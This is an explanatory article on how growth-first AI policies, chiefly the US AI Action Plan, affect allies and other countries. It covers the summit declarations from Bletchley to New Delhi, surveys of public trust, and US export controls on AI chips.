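# How governments pursuing fast AI growth deal with the concerns of allies and other countries

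## What growth-first AI policy is and what other countries ask of it

A growth-first AI policy aims above all at the rapid development and use of artificial intelligence. Governments that follow one keep regulation light and promote investment, energy supply and exports. The United States has had the clearest example since July 2025, though most large economies now have some version of it. Other countries take an interest because a few American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. What those companies' home governments permit, subsidise or restrict therefore affects users everywhere.

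Much of the argument concerns middle powers, countries that have significant economic and diplomatic influence but cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada are typical. Poorer countries have less to bargain with and worry more about getting the technology at all.

### The American plan of July 2025

The Trump administration's *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan, describes the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so speed comes first. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025), and most of them use one of three approaches.

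The plan relies partly on lighter regulation to speed up AI growth. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The plan directs the White House budget office to work with every federal agency to find, revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. Agencies that award AI-related funding are to consider how strictly a state regulates AI, and to limit funding where the state's rules could make the money less effective. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is to review its earlier investigations for legal theories that burden AI developers too heavily.

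The administration argues in its official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid quickly. Its proposals include exempting many data-centre projects from full environmental review, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power stations from closing early, and connecting new sources such as nuclear and advanced geothermal plants.

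Growth-first AI policy affects other countries most directly through exports. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in AGORA's archive copy, calls for the United States to sell its "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department picks groups of companies with packages to offer, and federal lenders help close the deals. The administration reasons that if America fails to meet the demand, these countries will buy from its rivals. The United States also has export controls, which are laws requiring a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to foreigners. The plan calls for stricter enforcement of the controls on AI chips, and for exploring chip features that would reveal which country a chip is in.

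The US administration wants allies to be "building on American technology". It also wants them to copy American export controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American firms may not. The penalties it names for backfilling are secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Kenton Thibaut argues that the US action plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance. This criticism largely holds, because the plan's concrete instructions are mostly about selling and compliance. It is a little harsh, though, since the plan also speaks of an enduring alliance and supports "like-minded nations working together".

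The administration is cooler still towards international bodies. It complains that too many efforts by the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the G7 and others have favoured "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. American diplomats are to argue in these bodies for approaches that promote innovation.

The plan also addresses the dangers of AI. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers. CAISI is the American testing institute, a state body that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. The plan funds research into how models work internally and sets up a centre for sharing warnings about AI-related security threats. But the testing serves American national security and the centre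 covers American critical infrastructure, so even a growth-first government that takes risk seriously can leave other countries asking who is addressing the risks they face.

### Growth is not only an American aim

Britain adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, with special zones where data centres get planning permission faster. Japan has selected Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, to develop Japanese models for robots and factories. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres backed by up to €10 billion of public money. China published its own action plan three days after the American one, and its current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of its industrial strategy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an analysis of how middle powers might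 keep some freedom of choice, mentions the Japanese, European and Chinese efforts.

Most governments want growth. They disagree mainly about what the fastest movers owe other countries, rather than about whether to choose growth or caution. The large gap in investment intensifies the disagreement. Brookings compares the entire European gigafactory programme, at €30 billion including private money, with the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

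### Four concerns

Other countries bring four different complaints to growth-first governments, and it helps to keep them apart.

Cross-border risk is harm that AI built or used in one country can cause in another. Suppose an attacker uses a Californian company's model to find a flaw in hospital software. The hospital that loses its records may be in Lisbon, and Portugal had no say in how the company tested the model. In its plan, the White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and that the risks in American models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. An ally can agree and add that an attack may hit its own territory first.

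Technological dependence is reliance on AI models, chips or cloud services that a foreign government could restrict. Noetra's planned computing cluster, part of a project meant to give Japan its own models, will run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Brookings notes that this keeps the project within reach of American law. The worry became more credible in June 2026, when an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. American firms also depend on other countries for European lithography machines and Korean memory chips. But losing access to a model can affect a country within hours, while a shortage of chipmaking equipment takes much longer to have an effect.

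A third complaint is about being excluded from AI's benefits, which include cheaper services, new industries, better medicine and a voice in setting standards. Kazakhstan shows how this could happen. It has joined both Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI models, and a rival Chinese-led organisation. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar Pax Silica's signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A country that wants technology from both sides could then lose access to one side's. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it, so it is weak evidence of settled policy. But its wording is broad, and Brookings worries that it could also cover a joint project of Japan, South Korea and Europe that had nothing to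 do with China.

Finally, other countries face pressure to weaken their own AI rules. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an audience of foreign governments that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", a line the administration later quoted in its plan. The speech did not compel governments to do anything, and the plan's penalties apply to export controls, which Washington wants its allies to tighten, rather than to safety rules, which it wants them to loosen. Governments may still respond to the pressure. Just Security points out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit. The timing suggests American influence, but Britain had its own growth plans and may have needed no push. The EU's AI Act is a better test of American pressure because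 it is a binding law with far more at stake for American companies.

### Why the concerns conflict

Other countries often raise these complaints together in a general call for more coordination, but a measure that answers one can make another worse. For example, a restriction on who may use a dangerous model, if it works, lowers cross-border risk because fewer attackers get the model. But every foreign hospital and ministry that had built its systems on the model then learns how dependent it was, and countries without approved access fall further behind.

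Open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and modify, let users avoid relying on a closed provider. The White House favours them partly for this reason, and Brookings recommends them to middle powers as a fallback in case access to closed models stops. But once the files are public, no government can take them back, even from people who want to misuse them. The cheapest strong open-weight models are also Chinese, so a regulator might regard using them in hospitals or power grids as the start of a new dependence on China.

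National projects involve a similar tradeoff. A country that trains its own frontier model relies less on other countries but adds another developer whose safety testing they must trust. It therefore seems fair to ask which of the four concerns a proposal eases and which it worsens. Governments rank these concerns differently. A government that already has access to American models may care most about keeping it, while one without access may care little about the details of testing.

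### What the public in other countries thinks

The best survey on trust is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and surveyed separate samples in the United States. It asked whether people trusted several governments to regulate AI effectively. The figures below are medians across all 25 countries.

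| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varied widely around the medians. Only 21% of adults in France, 25% in Sweden and 33% in Canada trusted the United States on this, compared with 58% in South Korea, 64% in India and 79% in Nigeria. In Nigeria, 79% also trusted China, but only 7% did in Japan. American allies in Europe were among the most doubtful of the United States, while people in several developing countries trusted both superpowers. Americans split 44% to 47% on whether to trust their own government.

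The interviews took place before the AI Action Plan came out, so they cannot show a reaction to it. The answers also partly reflect general feeling about the United States. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those who did not. General feeling has since worsened. *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (News Times, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, run from February to May 2026, which found sharply lower confidence in the United States as a reliable partner among many of its closest allies. According to WRVO (2026), China now has the better image in 25 of the 36 places and the United States in six. These findings on national image do not directly measure views on AI, but if the link that Poushter and colleagues found between liking the United States and trusting it to regulate AI still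 holds, that trust has probably fallen too.

People judge AI products more kindly than they judge governments. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Only 19% of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, and most people who distrusted American models used them anyway. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country.

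*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, and that the same person often felt both. Opinion had changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. It varies more between regions than from year to year. Drawing on several surveys, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while Europeans and North Americans are more sceptical. The fear of exclusion also exists in the leading country, the United States, where 51% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026 expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

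Polls like these suggest that a foreign leader who resists American terms on AI regulation would find support at home in much of Europe, but rather less in India or Nigeria.

### The forms a response can take

A growth-first government can answer these concerns in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest by how much each one limits the government's freedom to act. A weak option that governments use may do more good than a strong one they adopt but don't carry out.

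1. Consultation: a government asks others for their views before it acts and stays free to ignore them.
2. Joint declarations: governments sign a common statement of principles or aims. These are usually voluntary commitments, public promises that no court or regulator can enforce. The law firm White & Case notes that the AI principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7 place no legal obligations on businesses.
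3. Shared testing: testing institutes in different countries examine models together or exchange methods and results, ideally as independent evaluation, meaning testing by qualified people who do not work for the developer.
4. Incident channels: governments or companies agree on a line through which they tell each other quickly about a serious AI failure or attack.
5. Mutual recognition: one country accepts another's tests or approvals as good enough for its own rules.
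6. Guaranteed access: a supplier country promises that named partners will keep their models, chips or cloud services, and accepts conditions on when it may cut them off.
7. Binding limits with verification: states accept legal limits on what they or their companies may build or do, along with ways for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

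## The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four large AI summits, in Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each ended with a joint declaration. According to Time, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. The word "risk" no longer appeared in the New Delhi declaration. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration but signed the New Delhi one a year later, so the series shows fairly clearly what a growth-first government will accept in a shared text.

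| Summit | Endorsers, including organisations such as the EU | United States | Britain | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | Signed | Signed | Risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 | Signed | Signed | Safety, with promises from companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 | Refused | Refused | Investment, access and public benefit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 | Signed | Signed | Access, adoption and development |

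### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government published the first declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, in 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because developers fail to control them. They were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. They also accepted that many of these risks are "inherently international in nature", the concession that countries worried about cross-border risk most want from their more powerful partners.

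The Bletchley signatories made only modest commitments to address the risks they acknowledged. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop their own national policies in response, collaborating "as appropriate". They also resolved to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but set no danger threshold and gave no one inspection rights. The declaration also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so growth was part of the summit series from the start.

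A smaller group went a little further at the same meeting. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together to test models. China joined the statement of principle but is not on the list for this more practical step.

Only 11 parties, most of them Western, signed the Seoul summit's declaration, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The declaration named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. AI companies signed a separate and more useful document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its frontier models and when it would hold a model back.

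These commitments were voluntary, but outsiders could at least check whether a company had published its framework. CSIS reports that many of the companies had complied by February 2025, but does not give a number. None presented its framework at the Paris summit, where they preferred to show new products. Publication is also an easy test to pass, because each company writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds, and can revise both when a competitor pulls ahead.

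### What the Paris statement contained

France wanted a different kind of meeting from Bletchley, where Britain had capped attendance at 100 people. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used it to attract investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion for France. CSIS points out that the larger guest list helped him do this but made agreement on a text much harder.

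The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the resulting statement with a list of its 60 signatories. They were 58 countries, including China, India and Japan, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. (The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, is a different text.) The signatories' six priorities were to widen access to AI, make it trustworthy, help innovation while avoiding market concentration, improve AI's effects on work, make it environmentally sustainable, and coordinate its international governance. To pursue these, they announced a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed their support for the United Nations' planned global dialogue on AI governance and scientific panel.

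The statement gave safety one short paragraph and no longer mentioned catastrophic harm. The signatories praised the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but in diplomatic language noting something is weaker than supporting it. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk that false or manipulated content poses to "information integrity". The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

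### Two refusals

The United States and Britain therefore turned down a text that would have obliged them to do almost nothing.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. It complained, however, that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

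Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same explanation almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer. She also noted that Britain had signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross 2025). Taken at face value, the explanation means that Britain wanted a stronger text. But in 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains nothing on global governance or national security. It is hard to see how the stated objection could rule out the Paris declaration but not this one. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions, though that is a guess.

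The Law Gazette reported at the time that the United States declined to give its reasons for not signing. CSIS writes that American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If both governments' objections have been reported correctly, Britain wanted more on governance and security while the United States wanted less on other subjects, so strengthening the governance section would not have persuaded the Americans to sign.

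### Vice President Vance's argument

Vance gave the fullest account of American thinking in his speech to the Paris summit. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that AI safety had been the title of a conference a couple of years earlier (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the US would be the preferred partner of other countries. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said American AI would stay free of ideological bias and create jobs for American workers.

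Vance aimed his argument about regulation at his hosts. He said new rules deter innovators from taking the risks that progress needs and protect companies that already dominate the market, and he told his audience to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation. As evidence, he said that small firms face endless compliance costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that some have blocked European users. He thought countries should worry more about power stations and chip factories, because the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

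He said the United States wanted to work with everyone present and invited them to copy its approach if it suited them, but that it "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He also warned that countries that bought cheap technology from authoritarian states would be "chaining" themselves to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure.

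The point about incumbents has some merit, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a start-up can. It applies less to rules that cover only frontier models, because those would fall mainly on the few companies rich enough to build them. It doesn't apply to the Paris statement, which imposed no rules and called for avoiding market concentration. Vance's European examples were about personal data and online content, so they have little bearing on whether governments should test a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

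*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, quotes Vance as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But his four points did not address the worry a foreign government might have about attacks made with American models.

### The replies in Paris

On growth, Vance and his hosts were closer than the headlines suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented his speech as a clash with them, but DW reports that Macron also called for less red tape, while arguing for "trustworthy AI". Macron described a European model that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS notes that he left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

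Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance, who left before hearing her. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and promised to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that European companies and investors had pledged. Europe's reply was that it could also grow quickly and that trust would help. Neither leader seems to have pressed for firmer promises about frontier models.

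The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris summit's statement because it thought the text was too vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a response by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also criticised the summit but welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on AI safety. The critics would not necessarily have agreed on a better text. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and a return to the work already under way at the UN and other bodies.

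### What changed in New Delhi

India made the February 2026 summit bigger than the earlier ones, opening it to 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration.

The Indian government delayed publishing the New Delhi declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). By 24 February the declaration had 91 signatories, including late additions such as Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, Britain and the rest of the G7 endorsed it, as did the EU, China, Russia, Israel and Iran.

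The American delegation still opposed international rules. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that governance has to be local because the needs it serves are local, and that central control could make AI a tool of tyranny. He complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in forums such as the UN's dialogue. He said a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

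Kratsios's speech suited an audience outside Europe better than Vance's because it addressed dependence and exclusion directly. He told countries that full self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that they should build "sovereign" AI from the best parts available, which he said were American. He announced help with financing, a programme to fit foreign companies' products into American export packages, and technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. He said American firms could build a country's AI infrastructure, and afterwards "it's yours". But owning a data centre does not give a country control over its supply of new chips and models, as the suspension of Anthropic's two models showed four months later.

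So how could a government with these views sign? The text that the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces differs from the Paris statement on nearly every point that had reportedly bothered Washington:

- In Paris the signatories cited UN resolutions and promised more coordination in international governance. The New Delhi text mentions neither the UN nor governance, and its signatories cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty".
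- The references to human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity are gone.
- Energy-efficient AI, which also saves companies money, has replaced AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet".
- The word "safety" does not appear. A section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.
- The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognise" new initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, without promising to fund or join them.

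The changes match the reported objections closely enough to suggest that the drafters were seeking American support. Any bargaining happened early. A revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the leaders met, is almost identical to the final version.

Vague wording also let governments sign for opposite reasons. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the EU's endorsement as part of an effort at "strengthening global AI governance", an aim Kratsios rejected.

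Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration for having principles but no means of accountability or enforcement. Brookings is more hopeful that the signature may reveal some American openness to voluntary cooperation. Later events support a limited version of that view, in which Washington will join declarations when the content suits its policy. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the statement as aligning them on a pro-growth approach to AI.

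### What a worried ally gets from a declaration

The best results of the summits came from work that governments and experts did between meetings. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, but it still convenes an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings. For an ally that wants to know what an American model can do, that network is more useful than any of the four summit declarations.

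The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which in effect carries out the Bletchley promise of a shared scientific understanding. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led the first edition, which had more than a hundred contributors and came out a week before the Paris summit. The British government released the 2026 edition before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it, but the summit's declaration doesn't mention the report. That edition covers what general-purpose models can do, the evidence on their risks, and practical measures such as "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model shows a given dangerous ability. It also acknowledges that many tests are immature. A small country without its own laboratory can use such a report to question a supplier or design its own rules. But the report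 is a scientific assessment, and supporting it does not oblige a government to act on the findings.

The companies moved in the same direction as the governments. Their new "frontier AI commitments", made in New Delhi, include sharing evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* reports that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts on risk. That makes it easier for a company to neglect its Seoul promise, since companies have not been asked to account for it at any later summit.

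A summit declaration can put governments' admissions on record. The American and Chinese signatures on the Bletchley text still help anyone who has to argue that catastrophic risk is a proper subject for diplomacy. A declaration can also set a deadline for somebody to deliver something, and Seoul's, which had the fewest signatories of the four, did this best. But a declaration can't keep a model available, ensure that a hospital is warned about an attack or stop Washington from threatening a country over its technology laws.

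Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). An ally with limited influence would probably do better there to seek one promise with a deadline from a few governments and companies than another paragraph that 91 parties can sign. For example, it could seek a public account, by a set date, of whether developers have followed their own safety frameworks.

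## American rules on exporting AI chips to allies

The summit declarations did not require any government to change its policies, but American rules on chip exports can limit how large a data centre another country can build. Allies objected strongly to the version the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and offered to sell them more chips.

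### Why chips matter and how a licence works

Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, usually called GPUs, and need more of them to run the models for customers. Nvidia had over 80% of the GPU market in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Taiwanese factories make most of its chips, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule brings the chips under American law. A government with the money, electricity and engineers for a national AI project may therefore still need American permission to get the hardware.

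If the United States stops selling chips to a country, the pressure builds slowly. Chips already in a data centre keep running, but their owner gradually falls behind as others buy better ones.

The legal basis for the chip rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president restrict exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the auditor that works for Congress, explains that the Commerce Department administers most of these restrictions. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Before shipping a listed chip, the seller checks where it is going and who will own it. If no exception applies, the seller asks BIS for a licence. Officials then review the application under a published policy, usually a "presumption of approval"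 or a "presumption of denial", so the seller knows what answer to expect, though it isn't guaranteed.

### The diffusion framework of January 2025

The United States began requiring licences in 2022 for advanced chips going to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and in 2023 added some countries in Central Asia and the Middle East. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the requirement to the whole world in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, but exempted its closest partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as a compromise between American officials' desire for other countries to use American AI and their desire to keep the most capable systems physically within the United States and its closest allies.

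The framework put countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close partners could import chips without a licence. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands.
- Just over 20 countries under American arms embargoes, among them China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal.
- All other countries formed a large middle group with limits. It included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

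The limits used a measure called total processing performance, which adds up the computing power of all the chips in a shipment. The rule, BIS (2025), gave each middle-group country a total of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated that this equalled roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its total and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its allowance.

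One of two ways around the national limit was an exemption for small orders, which let a single buyer import about 1,700 top chips a year without a licence. That would be enough for a university or a hospital group, but too few to train a frontier model.

The other was "validated end user" status for trusted data-centre operators. Companies from the 18 partners and the United States could apply once and then build almost anywhere, if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips inside the top group and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Companies from the middle group could apply for one country at a time, with a ceiling that rose from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips sent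 to either kind of operator would not count against the host country's limit.

Operators with trusted status had to meet the strict security standard that American agencies use for sensitive cloud data, report their chips to BIS twice a year and let its officials inspect their records on site. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. Middle-group companies had to hand over customer lists as well, and their government needed an arrangement with Washington that either side could cancel.

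The framework also controlled model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that this control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The framework exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one.

### A German buyer and a Polish buyer

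Germany and Poland are both in the EU and NATO, but Germany was in the top group and Poland was not. The figures below are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time.

| | German company in Germany | Polish company in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| National limit, 2025–2027 | None | About 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| Licence-free purchases | Unlimited, after a one-time certification | About 1,700 per buyer per year |
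| Ceiling with trusted status | Not needed at home | About 120,000 in early 2026, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |

Suppose each company had wanted 60,000 chips for one data centre in early 2026. The German company would have signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the top group without permission, and then placed its order. The Polish company could not have bought that many with ordinary licences, even if no other Polish buyer had used any of the national allowance. It would have needed either trusted status or a deal between Warsaw and Washington.

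Few Polish buyers were near that size. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a briefing for a Polish foreign policy institute, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) estimated that Poland had around 5,000 advanced GPUs, mostly in universities and research centres. They expected the limit to have only minor effects in the short term, but thought that over time it would stop Polish companies from creating leading models, so Poland would have to import them.

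### What the objectors said

The European Commission protested on the day the framework came out. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two officials wrote that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". (Virkkunen used almost the same words in June 2026, after an American order had cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).)

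The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) notes that 17 of the 27 EU members were in the middle group. Members of the parliament complained that this divided the single market. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* said the decision could hold back the three countries' AI industries. According to Just Security, Israel was also unhappy.

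Companies objected for commercial reasons. NVIDIA called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, and said it would restrict technology already found in gaming computers without improving American security. An Oracle executive predicted that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80% and hand it to China, according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025). Microsoft's president made a similar but milder argument, comparing the situation with China's rapid rise in 5G telecoms.

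American officials responded to some of these objections. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI spread elsewhere. A senior official told reporters that the rule would speed up many sales, since even small orders had faced long delays. The National (2025) reported that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, dismissed the idea that controls were driving China to build its own chip industry, saying China had been doing that anyway.

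In *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, Combs (2025) reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, rejected the claim about lost revenue because demand for AI chips was so high that Nvidia could sell what it made. That was a good answer to Nvidia in the short run, and Oracle's 80% figure looks like lobbying. Buchanan's argument is less convincing about the long run, when supply might catch up with demand and a Chinese seller might offer chips without quotas.

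None of these replies explained to Lithuania or Portugal why they ranked below Spain. Officially, the United States sorted countries by their own export controls and by how closely their policies matched American interests, but Wójtowicz and Zaręba found the sorting hard to follow. Washington may have had a good reason for each decision, but because it gave none publicly, governments were left to conclude that it trusted them less than their neighbours.

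CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also warned that wealthy countries in the middle group would resent having their AI plans "depend on Washington's goodwill". It suggested that some of them might work together to build their own, less advanced set of technologies instead of trying to join the top group or turning to China.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". One of its reasons, which allies had already raised, was the harm to diplomatic relations from "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and export risks.

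The allies got what they had asked for, but Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft supported them, and the new administration wanted to sell chips abroad. The Baltic foreign ministers probably would not have succeeded alone.

The announcement was also only a press release, and the framework stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the department should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. During those 18 months, a foreign company planning a data centre could see that the old limits were suspended, but not what would replace them.

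European buyers were no longer subject to the quotas, but the US government still cared where the chips ended up. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American security standards to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", according to Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. The phrase almost certainly means China.

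### Export packages and the Gulf agreements

On 23 July 2025, the day his AI Action Plan came out, President Trump signed an order called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It told the Commerce Department to set up a programme within 90 days and invite groups of companies to propose export packages. Each package had to include chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for areas such as health care or farming. The companies would name the countries they wanted to sell to and the federal help they needed, such as loans or guarantees.

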